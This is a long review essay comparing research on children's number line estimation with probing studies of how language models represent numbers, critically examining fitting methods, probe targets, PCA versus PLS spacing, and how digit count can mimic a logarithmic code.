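*Unbounded number line estimation as a measure of numerical estimation* cites people's relative accuracy near the start, middle and end of bounded lines as evidence that they use landmarks. Accuracy near the ends is weak evidence, because estimates can't go past them, which limits how large the errors can be. Accuracy near the middle is stronger evidence, because the midpoint isn't marked.

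### What a correction teaches

Opfer and Siegler's feedback experiment was probably the most persuasive evidence for a sudden shift. After one correction near 150, most children's marks became linear. In 2011, Opfer, Siegler and Young fitted the proportion formula to data from children who had received corrections. They found that b changed abruptly and took this as further support for a switch between scales.

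Barth and colleagues answered that a correction probably leaves b alone and gives the child a new landmark, which a child can adopt at once. With landmarks at L and U on either side of a number, the formula becomes

y = L + (U − L)·(x − L)^b / ((x − L)^b + (U − x)^b)

A child with b = 0.5 who uses only the ends of a 0–1000 line as landmarks would put 50 at 187 and 150 at 296. If she learns where 150 belongs and uses it as another landmark, she would put 50 at 62, without any change in how she stores numbers. So correcting one number can improve her placement of others that the experimenter never mentioned.

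Barth's group then tested this prediction in a randomised experiment with 117 second graders. *How feedback improves children's numerical estimation* (2016) reports that the effects of feedback matched the proportion account's quantitative predictions and did not support a shift between whole representations.

A landmark at 5 does not explain why children corrected near 5 in the original experiment improved most around 150, where it should have almost no effect. With b = 0.5, the formula puts 150 at 296 whether or not the child uses 5. Perhaps the correction also made children pay attention to the 1000 at the other end. A child who follows the plain power law, scaled to reach 1000, would put 150 at 387, then move it to 296 after taking that end into account. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation more flexible, because a correction can now add a landmark, draw attention to an existing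 one, or both.

The two accounts also predict different improvements in the marks. A switch to a linear scale should improve marks everywhere. Adding a landmark at 150 should improve marks below 150 but move the mark for 300 slightly the wrong way, from 396 to 419. An experiment could check this directly by correcting the mark for one number and then testing many numbers on both sides of it.

### A mixture of two scales

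Later defences of the shift account use a formula that blends a straight line with a logarithm. In the notation used here, the mixed log-linear model is

y = a·[(1 − λ)·x + λ·(R / ln R)·ln x]

where λ (lambda) is the weight of the logarithm and a stretches or shrinks the whole curve. Marks are linear when λ is 0 and logarithmic when it is 1. With λ = 0.5 and a = 1, a child would put 20 at 43 and 80 at 88 on the 0–100 line. The formula lets psychologists describe a gradual change, so a child no longer has to count as either logarithmic or linear.

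It doesn't explain where the blend comes from. A child might store a single scale of intermediate shape, or might use a logarithmic scale on half the trials and a linear one on the rest. In the second case, the child's marks for 20 would cluster around 65 and 20, with few near 43. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to look at the spread of a child's repeated marks for the same number.

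Cicchini, Anobile and Burr used the mixed formula in 2014 to argue that compression comes from answers drifting towards recently seen numbers, not from the store. If the drift were equally strong for all numbers, it would reduce the slope but leave the marks on a straight line. If people are less certain about large numbers and so rely more on earlier trials, the line bends. Suppose recent numbers average 50, and a person gives that average a weight of 0.1 when judging 20 and 0.4 when judging 80. The marks fall at 23 and 68, so the upper half of the scale takes up less room than the lower half.

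Their evidence came from five adults who placed sets of dots on a line. The adults' marks drifted towards the previous number, most strongly when they did a colour task at the same time. The colour task also raised λ from 0.11 to 0.38.

Kim and Opfer, in *Development of Numerosity Estimation*, used the first trial as a test because no earlier trial could influence it. They showed sets of 5 to 29 dots and gave different people different sets first, so that the first marks covered the whole range. In their first experiment, with 20 adults, λ was 0.60 on the first trial and 0 on the sixtieth. In the second, λ fell from 0.70 to 0.18 over 20 trials for 80 adults, but was 1 on both the first and last trials for 70 children aged 5 and 6. The adults in the first experiment did drift towards the previous number, but their marks followed a straighter line over the trials.

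This is strong evidence that drift towards recent trials isn't the only cause of compression, although the first figure of 0.60 depends on one mark from each of 20 people. It is weaker evidence against the broader idea that people rely on expectations when they are unsure, because they can already have expectations on the first trial. Cicchini and colleagues (2021) defend this broader idea and attribute the compression to uncertainty and prior assumptions rather than an innate logarithmic code.

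### Eight versions of the task

By this time each side preferred its own version of the task. In a 2017 paper on numerals, Kim and Opfer found that the mixed formula predicted marks better than the competing cyclic formulas on both bounded and unbounded lines. In a 2020 comment, Cohen and Ray discussed experimental bias in number line tasks and introduced a version meant to avoid it. Kim and Opfer replied that children's marks are compressed with or without a labelled end.

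Qin and colleagues had meanwhile given eight versions of the task to the same 158 people, 118 children from kindergarten to second grade and 40 adults. Each version used either numerals or dots, did or did not have a labelled end at 30, and did or did not show where 15 belonged. The table gives the share of participants whose marks the mixed formula fitted better than its rivals did.

| Numbers shown as | Labelled end | 15 not shown | 15 shown |
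|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | Yes | 84% | 70% |
| Numerals | No | 100% | 73% |
| Dots | Yes | 93% | 96% |
| Dots | No | 100% | 96% |

In every version, λ fell with age. It was also higher on unbounded lines than on bounded ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the labelled end creates the compression. Participants with a high λ on one version tended to have a high λ on the others. The correlation was 0.70 between numerals on bounded and unbounded lines, but only 0.45 between numerals and dots on bounded lines. The cause of the curve in a person's marks therefore seems to depend more on the kind of number than on the kind of line. Age probably accounts for part of these correlations, since they pool kindergartners with adults.

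The percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Both 100 per cent figures come from comparing the mixed formula with a single alternative. The mixed formula also includes a straight line as a special case, so it can fit better even when a person's marks show no compression. On the bounded lines, the alternatives were also mixtures. One of them blended the plain power law with the one-cycle and two-cycle formulas, whereas Slusser's group had proposed that a child follows one of these at a time.

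A blended rival pays a price for its extra values. Qin's group compared formulas with AICc, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises adjustable values:

AICc = n·ln(S / n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of marks, S is the sum of squared errors, and k is the number of adjustable values, including the size of the noise. The formula with the lowest score wins. With 20 marks, raising k from 3 to 5 raises the penalty from 7.5 to 14.3, so the larger formula needs an S 29 per cent lower to match the smaller formula's score. The penalty is reasonable, but it can make a blend lose even when one of its parts would have won alone.

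Qin, Kim and Opfer (2024), in *Varieties of Number-Line Estimation*, combine the eight-version data with a systematic review and favour the shift account. Across the eight versions, the mixed formula was the better one for 88.84 per cent of participants. This is the 2017 figure, so the review adds a literature survey but not an independent replication. Its conclusion is also more modest than the original inference from the marks children make to how they store magnitudes. They conclude that representations of magnitude play the largest part in the task, which leaves room for landmarks and measuring skills to play a smaller one.

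That seems about right for the compression itself, which persists when the labelled end of the line is removed. It seems too confident about development, because a falling λ could still reflect children getting better at using the line as well as a change in how they represent magnitude.

Other recent results are mixed. Ruiz, Kohnen and Bull (2023), in *Number Line Estimation Patterns and Their Relationship With Mathematical Performance*, fitted five formulas to the marks of 324 kindergartners in Singapore and found that two or more fit about equally well for many children. In *More linear than log?*, children aged 3 to 5 placed sets of dots, and a straight line generally fit their marks better than a logarithm. This counts against the view that a logarithmic scale comes first, especially since the slightly older children in Kim and Opfer's study placed dots fully logarithmically.

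### Lessons for other readouts

Changing the readout is most informative when the numbers stay the same. In *Fast or Slow?*, Candia, Deprez and colleagues (2015) asked university students to place numbers, shown as dots or words, on a line from 0 to 130. Slow responses were linear for both. Fast responses to dots were compressed, while fast responses to words bent the other way over part of the range. The students presumably didn't store the numbers differently when they hurried, so at least some of the bending came from how they produced an answer.

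Another useful check is to try inputs that have no magnitude. *The Importance of Ordinal Information in Interpreting Number/Letter Line Data* describes people placing letters of the alphabet on a line. Letters have an order but no magnitude, yet people spaced them as evenly as numbers, and a straight line fitted every participant's placements better than a logarithmic curve. Evenly spaced placements can therefore come from knowing a sequence. Likewise, a language model whose hidden states for numbers lie in order along a line may represent only their sequence.

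Rival formulas need to be tested where their predictions differ, so good coverage of the middle of the range may not be enough. With λ = 0.5 and a = 0.77, the mixed formula puts 20, 50 and 80 at 33, 52 and 67. The one-cycle formula with b = 0.5 puts them at 33, 50 and 67. Ordinary scatter would hide the difference. But at 99 the mixed formula gives 77 and the one-cycle formula gives 91, so a few marks near the end would help tell the formulas apart more than dozens near the middle.

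Penalties for flexibility help keep models from fitting noise, but they only rank the formulas that researchers chose to compare. Ruiz and colleagues point out that there is no absolute standard for a good model here, and that researchers seldom report how narrowly the best model beat the others for each child. When two models score almost equally well, researchers should treat the result as a near tie, even if their software prints a single best model.

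Averages can also create a pattern that no individual shows. If half the children in a class put 20 at 20 and the other half put it at 65, the mean is about 43, which is where a child with λ = 0.5 would put it. *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, published in 2026, gives an example from real data. It compares models using BIC, another score that penalises adjustable values and is better when lower. In an estimation task, a logarithmic code scored better than a linear one by more than 380 points. In a task where people told numbers apart, the logarithmic code was better by 2.1 points when the analysis pooled everyone's responses, but worse by 2.6 when it fitted each person separately.

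## What have probes reported about numbers in language models?

Zhu and colleagues reported that language models encode the value of numbers linearly in their hidden states. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that the spacing between encoded numbers is closer to logarithmic. These results conflict much less than their wording suggests, because Zhu's probes predicted the logarithms of the numbers.

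### Probing addition problems

Zhu's group, who first circulated their work as *Language Models Understand Numbers, at Least Partially* (2024), gave 9,000 addition problems to LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, with 1,000 problems for each number length from two to ten digits. Each problem asked for the sum of two numbers of equal length, a and b. At every layer, they fitted probes to read a and b at their last digits and the model's own answer at the last token of the prompt.

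A probe using only the digit count of *a* would get an R² of about 0.99 on numbers drawn this way, so the high R² at every layer is weak evidence by itself that the model represents magnitude.

As a control, Zhu's group drew a third number, c, for each problem, with the same digit count as a and b, and trained probes to predict it even though it did not appear in the text. A probe could infer the digit count of c from that of a, but nothing else about c. The probes predicted a and b better than c, so the hidden states contain more information about a and b than their digit count. That extra information could still be as simple as the first digit.

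The probes' mistakes also changed from layer to layer. At layer 0 of LLaMA-2-7B, they gave similar predictions for numbers of the same length, whatever their digits. By layer 10 the predictions followed the true values closely, and by layer 30 they were noisier again. Zhu's group conjecture that the model first estimates a number from its length and then refines the estimate. The pattern at layer 0 is good evidence that early layers mostly reflect length. The idea of refinement is more speculative, because later layers could instead be adding information about individual digits.

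### A linear readout of a logarithm

Zhu's group used the logarithm of the number as the probe's target in every experiment, so equal distances along the probe's direction represent equal ratios between numbers. They didn't test whether a linear scale fits better.

They did test whether the readout needs to be nonlinear, by comparing the linear probes with small neural networks that had one hidden layer of 256 units. The networks had no clear advantage. So "linearly" describes how the numbers are read out, not how they are spaced.

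Later papers describe this result in different ways. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* correctly describes the code as linear "in log-space". *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) cites Zhu for quantities that can be "linearly decoded" but doesn't mention the logarithm, and it rounds the output of its own linear probe to the nearest integer. AlquBoj and colleagues cite Zhu for the assumption that models represent numbers in a "uniform linear fashion", which is wrong. Cacioli writes that Zhu found linear targets work better than logarithmic ones, but Zhu never compared the two.

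Zhu's group suggested that their probes had poor precision because the model might encode numbers nonlinearly or imprecisely. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* supports the first explanation for a different set of models. It compares four probes, including one that predicts a logarithm and one built from sine waves, on the input vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. The sine-wave probe recovered the exact value of numbers it had not seen in training almost every time, but its accuracy fell to zero when the researchers shuffled the vectors. OLMo 2 32B was an exception. According to *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2026), different model families develop equivalent wave patterns, and ignoring these patterns distorts estimates of how accurately models encode numbers.

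A low score can therefore result from the probe rather than the model. But the sine-wave study does not show that Zhu's models stored exact values, because the models it tested have a separate token for every number up to 999, while Zhu's models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, split numbers into single digits.

### Changing the hidden states

Zhu's group also changed hidden states in Mistral-7B while it added four-digit numbers. In one experiment, they ran the model with 9999 in place of a, copied the hidden state at one digit, and pasted it into the original run at the same place. For 5678 + 1234, they did this at layer 8:

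| Digit of 5678 replaced | Model's answer | Equivalent problem |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 |
| 5 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
| 6 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| 7 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| 8 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |

In the last row, a probe can read the value of the whole number at the last digit of 9999. Pasting in that digit's hidden state raised the sum by one, as if only the last digit had changed. If the model used the whole value, the sum should have changed to 11233. Probes could also read a and b at later words in the prompt, but replacing the hidden states there had almost no effect on the answer. Both results suggest that the model was not adding the magnitudes the probes found.

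The evidence is better for the model's answer. Here the researchers pushed the hidden state h along the direction of the probe's weights w, at six consecutive layers and for every token the model generated:

h′ = h + 2·w / |w|

A push counted as successful if the model then gave a larger number. Pushing at layers 14 to 19 worked best, succeeding on 73 per cent of 1,000 problems, far above the baseline. For 2936 + 3519, for example, the answer rose from 6455 to 12515. In the same example, pushing at layers 0 to 5 produced gibberish, and pushing at layers 25 to 30 changed nothing.

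This shows that the direction affects the size of the answer, but not that it works as a scale. On a logarithmic scale, the same push should multiply small and large answers by the same factor, while on a linear scale it should add the same amount to each. Counting how many answers got larger can't distinguish the two. When Zhu's group tried to move the answer by a chosen amount, the model kept giving its original answer. They suggest that the push may have moved the hidden state outside the range the model normally produces.

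### Number groups around powers of ten

AlquBoj and colleagues studied how models space numbers. They used groups of numbers around powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1020, along with 1 to 20. Each prompt set three random numbers equal to themselves and left a fourth unfinished, as in "14=14, 1003=1003, 95=95, 100=". They took the hidden state at the final equals sign and kept only the cases where the model then repeated the number correctly.

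They then used PCA or PLS to reduce each hidden state to one position on a line. If p(i) is the average position of group i, their scaling index β comes from fitting

p(i + 1) − p(i) ≈ α·βⁱ

where α sets the overall size of the gaps. A linear scale makes each gap ten times the previous one, so β is 10. A logarithmic scale makes the gaps equal, so β is 1. Below 1, the spacing is more compressed than a logarithm. Values between 1 and 10 correspond to a power law, since positions proportional to nᵇ give β = 10ᵇ. A β of 2, for example, means an exponent of 0.30.

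As a control, the researchers replaced the numbers with random letter strings of matching token length. To rank the strings, they gave each letter an arbitrary value and treated the string as a number in base 26. Because the values are arbitrary, only the length of a string can help the model match the ranking. The table shows the PCA results at the layer where the line explained the most variance. Each cell gives the figure for numbers, then the figure for letters.

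| Model | Rank correlation | β | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 / 0.45 | 0.83 / 1.21 | 0.60 / 0.24 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.31 / 0.16 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 / 0.11 | 0.58 / 0.80 | 0.32 / 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 / 0.89 | 1.05 / 0.60 | 0.44 / 0.22 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.41 / 0.56 | 1.14 / 0.16 | 0.48 / 0.19 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.93 / 0.57 | 1.33 / 0.47 | 0.35 / 0.17 |

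AlquBoj's group conclude that models arrange numbers along a compressed line and that random letters lack the same structure. The comparison with letters supports this conclusion best in LLaMA-2-7B and GPT-2 Large, where the main direction of variation orders numbers well and letters badly. Even in these models, the ordering might reflect the length of numerals, which a model could track without tracking the length of meaningless letter strings.

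In Pythia-2.8B, letter strings and numbers have almost identical order and spacing. Mistral-7B also orders letter strings well, and compresses them more than it compresses numbers. LLaMA-3.1-8B orders letter strings better than numbers. Letter strings have no magnitude, so an ordered and compressed line can occur without magnitude.

The rank correlations for numbers are also less impressive than they look, because the groups are so far apart. With six groups of equal size, a line that ordered the groups correctly but shuffled the numbers within each would score 0.97. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model places 998 before 1004.

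The line explains more variance for numbers than for letter strings in all six models, which is the most consistent difference in the table. This difference could come from how the researchers chose the items. The numbers from 9981 to 10020 all begin with 99 or 100, while random strings of the same length can begin with any letters. Random letters add variation unrelated to length, which reduces the share of variance a single line can explain. Letter strings that differed only in their last two characters would have made a fairer comparison.

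### Why PCA and PLS give different spacing

The PLS results for the same models look rather different. The targets were the raw numbers and the base-26 values of the letter strings. The results are from the layers where PLS had the highest R².

| Model | Rank correlation, numbers / letters | β, numbers / letters |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.93 / 0.88 | 2.62 / 0.91 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.78 / 0.90 | 4.65 / 0.95 |
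| GPT-2 Large | 0.96 / 0.81 | 1.15 / 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 / 0.86 | 14.87 / 1.62 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.93 / 0.93 | 2.00 / 0.88 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.91 / 0.93 | 1.93 / 0.97 |

For numbers, β is higher under PLS than under PCA in every model. AlquBoj's group explains that the target of PLS influences the spacing. For example, suppose a hidden state has three entries. The first switches from 0 to 1 at 10, the second at 100 and the third at 1000, so 1 is (0, 0, 0), 10 is (1, 0, 0), 100 is (1, 1, 0) and 1000 is (1, 1, 1). The table gives the gaps between the four numbers on the resulting line, in units of the gap from 1 to 10.

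| Method | Target | 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1000 | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | none | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.0 |
| PLS | log₁₀ n | 1 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.0 |
| PLS | n | 1 | 1.97 | 2.61 | 1.5 |

PLS weights each entry by its covariance with the target. On the raw scale, 1000 is so far above the other numbers that the entry distinguishing it from them gets the largest weight, which widens the spacing at the top of the line. The hidden states are the same in all three rows and encode only digit count, yet PCA yields the β of a logarithm.

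Using PLS on raw numbers will therefore tend to give a more linear scale than using PCA or a logarithmic target. This probably explains much of the difference between the two tables, although the layers differ too. PCA isn't a neutral measure either. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the direction it finds barely orders the numbers, while PLS finds one at another layer that orders them well. The line in the PCA table also leaves 40 to 69 per cent of the variance in the numbers unexplained, so its spacing may not match the distances between the full hidden states.

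AlquBoj et al. overstate their findings when they conclude that only PCA reveals systematic compression. PLS also shows compression in five of the six models, where β is between 1.15 and 4.65. These values correspond to exponents from 0.06 to 0.67, below the exponent of 1 for a linear scale. The exception is Mistral-7B, but its β of 14.87 has a standard deviation of 8.28 and is too uncertain to interpret.

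The results for letters are a bigger problem for the logarithmic interpretation. Under PLS, β for letters is between 0.88 and 0.97 in five models, closer to a perfect logarithm than most of the β values for numbers. String length alone can therefore produce a β near 1.

PLS predicted numbers better than letters, with an R² of 0.67 to 0.81 against 0.44 to 0.63, but the numbers were easier to predict. Every number near 10,000 has almost the same value, so knowing its group is enough to predict it. A five-letter string can have almost any value up to 26⁵, depending mostly on its first letter. Length alone would give an R² near 1 for the numbers but only about 0.7 for the letters, so a model that tracked only length could produce a gap of roughly this size.

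### A logarithm over a narrow range

AlquBoj's group suggest another reason why researchers report linear codes, which is that a logarithm looks nearly straight over a narrow range, as it did on the children's line from 900 to 1000. What counts is the ratio of the largest number to the smallest. If the range runs from m to r·m, a logarithmic scale places its midpoint at

ln((1 + r) / 2) / ln r

of the way along. From 1 to 1000, the midpoint falls at 90 per cent, which is easy to distinguish from 50. From 100 to 1000 it falls at 74 per cent. From 1900 to 2000 it falls at 50.6 per cent, less than a year away from where a linear scale would put it.

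The warning about narrow ranges is fair for studies of birth years. For example, *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, by El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, used PLS to find the directions behind questions such as whether one footballer was born before another. A model could answer such questions using either a linear or a logarithmic scale. But a narrow range can't explain Zhu's result, which covers nine orders of magnitude. Cacioli also uses the narrow-range argument to reconcile Zhu's result with that of AlquBoj's group, but the logarithmic target already reconciles them.

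AlquBoj's group also applied PLS to facts that models recall, using 1,000 birth years and populations. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the rank correlation was 0.84 for birth years and 0.63 for populations. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.62, respectively. The group interprets a β of 0.50 for birth years in the larger model as strong compression.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a β of 1 indicates a logarithmic code only when the groups lie at powers of ten. Here the answers were split into four groups of equal size. If the groups were evenly spaced between 1500 and 2000, a linear code would give a β of 1 and a logarithmic code about 0.93, so 0.50 would fit neither. If each group instead contained the same number of people, and most of the celebrities were born recently, the gaps between groups would shrink towards the present even in a model that spaced years evenly.

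### Two ways of writing the same number

The numerals 570 and 5.7 × 10² express the same quantity with different characters, so a probe that reads magnitude should give the same prediction for both. Fengting Yuchi, Li Du and Jason Eisner tested this in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. They built 11,200 questions of the form "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" from numbers with two to nine digits. They probed seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe in Mistral-7B predicted the logarithms of both kinds of numeral with an R² above 0.998 and a median error of about 2.3 per cent.

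The researchers probed the hidden state at each numeral's last token, which in scientific notation is the exponent. The exponent in 5.7 × 10² places the number between 100 and 1000. A probe can get this range from a single character, so the exponent is a surface cue, much like digit count. The exponent can account for most of the R², but not for the small error. A probe using only the exponent would have a median error of roughly 58 per cent, so the hidden state must also contain information about the leading digits, such as the 5.7.

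It doesn't follow that the model has combined the two parts into one magnitude. The logarithm of 5.7 × 10² is a sum:

log₂(5.7 × 10²) = log₂ 5.7 + 2·log₂ 10

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, so it can add the coefficient and exponent terms itself even if the model stores them separately. Writing 570 as 57 × 10¹ or 0.57 × 10³ would be a useful check, because the exponent changes while the magnitude stays the same.

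The probes also transferred poorly between notations. A probe trained only on decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had 0.34 on decimals. This is compatible with the mixed probe's success. If a model stored decimals in one entry and scientific numerals in another, a probe with equal weights on both would read every number correctly, but a probe trained on one notation would not learn to use the other entry. The transfer scores are well above zero, so the two codes seem to overlap, but the codes are far from a single scale that works for any notation.

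The best R² for Mistral-7B fell to 0.51 on numerals in real scientific papers, and the median error rose to 19 per cent. Yuchi's group suggest that numbers play many more roles in papers than in the artificial questions, and that the model may represent them in different subspaces. They also say that the probes were so precise on the artificial questions only because they had fitted a very specific prompt. The R² and median error for papers are hard to reconcile unless a minority of predictions were very far off. If the errors followed a bell curve with that median, an R² of 0.51 would mean that the numbers in the papers typically varied by a factor of only about 1.4.

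### Comparisons that models get wrong

Yuchi's group also trained a classifier probe, which uses a weighted sum of the hidden state at the end of the question to predict which number is larger. They compared the probe with the model's own answers after a single worked example. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on the task) with and without an extra term for the probe. The table gives the percentage of correct comparisons.

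| Model | Classifier probe | Own answers | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with probe term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

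The gap between the first two columns is the reason for the paper's title. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose hidden states the researchers could not probe, answered 94 per cent of the questions correctly, so the task was much harder for the small models.

The classifier's accuracy is not strong evidence that the models represent magnitude. Yuchi's group built each pair from numbers of the same digit length, so a probe could not succeed by comparing lengths. But if each number is equally likely to start with any digit from 1 to 9, comparing the first digits and guessing when they match gives the right answer 94 per cent of the time. Three of the seven classifiers did about that well. In four models, the classifier was much better than the magnitude probes at comparing close numbers, so it probably used more than the first digits.

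The models may have scored low because they saw only one worked example, which is a simpler explanation than hidden knowledge they can't express. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, and when the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama-2-7B switched its choice to match. All the models did better with more examples. The classifier had learned from 8,000 labelled questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on those questions raised the models' average to 91.6 per cent, closing most of the gap with the classifier.

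The extra term rewards the model during fine-tuning for having hidden states from which the classifier can tell which number is larger:

total loss = language loss + 0.02 × classifier loss

A loss is the error that training tries to reduce. The loss term raised average accuracy from 91.6 to 94.8 per cent. This gain of 3.22 points is over ordinary fine-tuning, not over the base models as stated in the abstract. About half of it comes from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and without that model the average gain is 1.9 points. Llama-3.1-8B became slightly worse.

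Yuchi's group take the gain as evidence that better internal representations of numbers cause better answers. The gain does suggest that training the hidden states helps, but the classifier learns the same comparison that the model has to answer, so the extra loss term is partly more training on the same task. The researchers also tried adding the loss from the probes that predict magnitudes, which would have tested the role of magnitude more directly, but this did not improve the answers. They suggest that those probes were already so accurate on these questions that they had little room to improve.

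## Can the number of digits produce a number line by itself?

When children mark numbers on a line, their spacing can look logarithmic even if they space one-digit numbers evenly on one scale and two-digit numbers evenly on another. Korbinian Moeller, Silvia Pixner, Liane Kaufmann and Hans-Christoph Nuerk proposed this in 2009 for first graders, whose marks they described as two straight segments that meet at 10. If they are right, the bend comes from the way people write numbers. A similar problem arises with language models. The number of digits in a numeral rises almost in step with the logarithm of its magnitude, so a model that represents only digit count could appear to contain a logarithmic number line.

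### Two straight segments in children's marks

The two-segment formula puts the mark for a number x at

y = a + b₁·x, if x is 10 or less

y = a + 10·b₁ + b₂·(x − 10), if x is more than 10

Here a is the starting point, b₁ is the slope for one-digit numbers and b₂ the slope for two-digit numbers. Dackermann, Huber and colleagues (2015) explain why b₁ might be steeper in *An integration of competing accounts on children's number line estimation*. Young children may not understand that the distance from 10 to 60 is exactly ten times the distance from 1 to 6. If they know only that it is somewhat larger, they give the one-digit numbers too much room. As they learn to combine tens and units, the slopes become more alike until the marks follow a single line.

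The segments are hard to distinguish from a logarithmic curve. Suppose both curves put 1 at 0, 10 at 50 and 100 at 100. The logarithm then puts 4 at 30 and 40 at 80, while the segments put them at 17 and 67. The curves are never more than about 13 units apart, and a first grader's marks can easily scatter that much.

Dackermann's group reanalysed the 2009 data, which came from 128 Austrian children at the end of first grade. Each child marked 18 numbers, five of them below 10, on a 0–100 line. The researchers fitted six formulas to each child's marks and tested them on marks left out of the fit. In the table, adjusted R² and AICc both penalise formulas with more adjustable values, and the typical error is measured on the left-out marks.

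| Formula | Adjustable values | Adjusted R² | AICc above the best | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 0.59 | 11.0 | 16.2 |
| Logarithmic | 2 | 0.69 | 7.4 | 14.3 |
| One-cycle | 1 | 0.49 | 12.2 | 16.8 |
| Two-cycle | 1 | 0.04 | 23.0 | 23.5 |
| Two segments, break at 10 | 3 | 0.77 | 0 | 13.1 |
| Two segments, free break | 4 | 0.77 | 4.3 | 13.2 |

The segments predicted the left-out marks best, so their extra adjustable values were probably not just fitting noise. But they beat the logarithm by only about one unit on a line of 100. Moeller and Nuerk also co-wrote the reanalysis, which used their own earlier data, so it isn't an independent replication.

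Ebersbach, Luwel and colleagues (2008), in *The relationship between the shape of the mental number line and familiarity*, had already proposed a different reason for the break, which was children's familiarity with the numbers. They asked 78 children aged 5 to 9 to place numbers on a line, and used a counting test to measure which numbers each child knew. Two straight segments fitted the marks better than a logarithmic curve or a single straight line, and the break tended to come at a larger number for children who were familiar with more numbers. The researchers interpreted the results using the accumulator model, in which the stored spacing of numbers is linear.

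The break should fall in different places for different children if familiarity causes it, but always at 10 if the second digit does. When Dackermann and colleagues let its position vary, it fell at 11.78 on average. They argue that children finishing first grade must know numbers beyond 12, so the second digit is the better explanation. This is reasonable, but children's individual breaks could be far apart and still average near 10. A 0–1000 line would be more informative, because the digit-count account predicts another break at 100, whereas the familiarity account predicts one wherever the child's knowledge of numbers ends. As of 2015, researchers had tested only the familiarity account on that range.

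Digits cannot explain all compression in people's marks. The Mundurucu compressed sets of one to ten dots, which have no digits. Qin and colleagues found that people who compressed numerals more also tended to compress dots more, which suggests a partly shared cause. *More linear than log?* tested for separate segments in young children's placements of dots. It concluded that the children used a single scale, because each formula fitted the sets of 5 to 16 dots worse than the full range. The worse fit is weak evidence for a single scale. A narrower range usually lowers the fit even when the scale is the same, because the true values vary less while the scatter stays as large.

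Ebersbach, Luwel and Verschaffel (2013) call for research on what causes the errors rather than a further search for the best formula in *Comparing apples and pears in studies on magnitude estimations*. Dackermann and colleagues suggest that several accounts may be right at different ages, with place value mattering most around the end of first grade and proportion judgments becoming common once children know the range well.

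The 2009 paper doesn't support the claim for which AlquBoj and colleagues cite it, that people still encode numbers logarithmically after schooling when they estimate or handle large numbers. Its participants were first graders, the largest number was 99, and a logarithmic curve fitted worse than the line segments. *Unbounding the mental number line*, which Moeller and Nuerk co-wrote, presents the results as evidence that children need to understand place value, and denies they show that the children's marks directly reflect stored magnitude.

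### How much digit count reveals about the logarithm

A positive whole number n has

digit count = floor(log₁₀ n) + 1

digits, where floor means rounding down. For example, the logarithm of 200 is 2.30, which rounds down to 2, so 200 has three digits. Digit count therefore gives the whole-number part of the logarithm and leaves out only the fraction.

Suppose a researcher picks numbers spread evenly over log₁₀ n, across K whole decades. A decade is a range such as 10 to 100, whose top is ten times its bottom. Values spread evenly over an interval of width w have a variance of w²/12, so the logarithms have a total variance of K²/12. Numbers with the same digit count have logarithms spread over an interval of width 1, which leaves a variance of 1/12 that digit count cannot explain. The share it explains is

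1 − (1/12) / (K²/12) = 1 − 1/K²

When numbers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, digit count explains 75 per cent of the variance in their base-10 logarithms over two decades, 89 per cent over three and 97 per cent over six. Each extra digit raises the mean logarithm by exactly 1, so a linear probe can reach these scores using digit count alone.

Digit count explains less if the researcher gives every whole number from 1 to a million the same chance, because about 90 per cent of the sample then has six digits. Natural logarithms make this case easier to work out, and changing the base does not affect the share. A number in the sample is approximately a million times U, where U is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of ln U is 1, so the total variance is also 1. Among numbers with the same digit count, n is a power of ten times x, where x is spread evenly between 1 and 10. Integrating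 over that range gives

mean of ln x = (10 ln 10 − 9) / 9 = 1.558

mean of (ln x)² = (10 (ln 10)² − 20 ln 10 + 18) / 9 = 2.774

variance of ln x = 2.774 − 1.558² ≈ 0.345

Digit count therefore explains about 65.5 per cent of the variance. An R² of 0.9 would be well above what digit count can produce in this sample, but below what it can produce when numbers are spread evenly on a log scale over six orders of magnitude. Researchers cannot judge a probe's score without knowing how the numbers were chosen.

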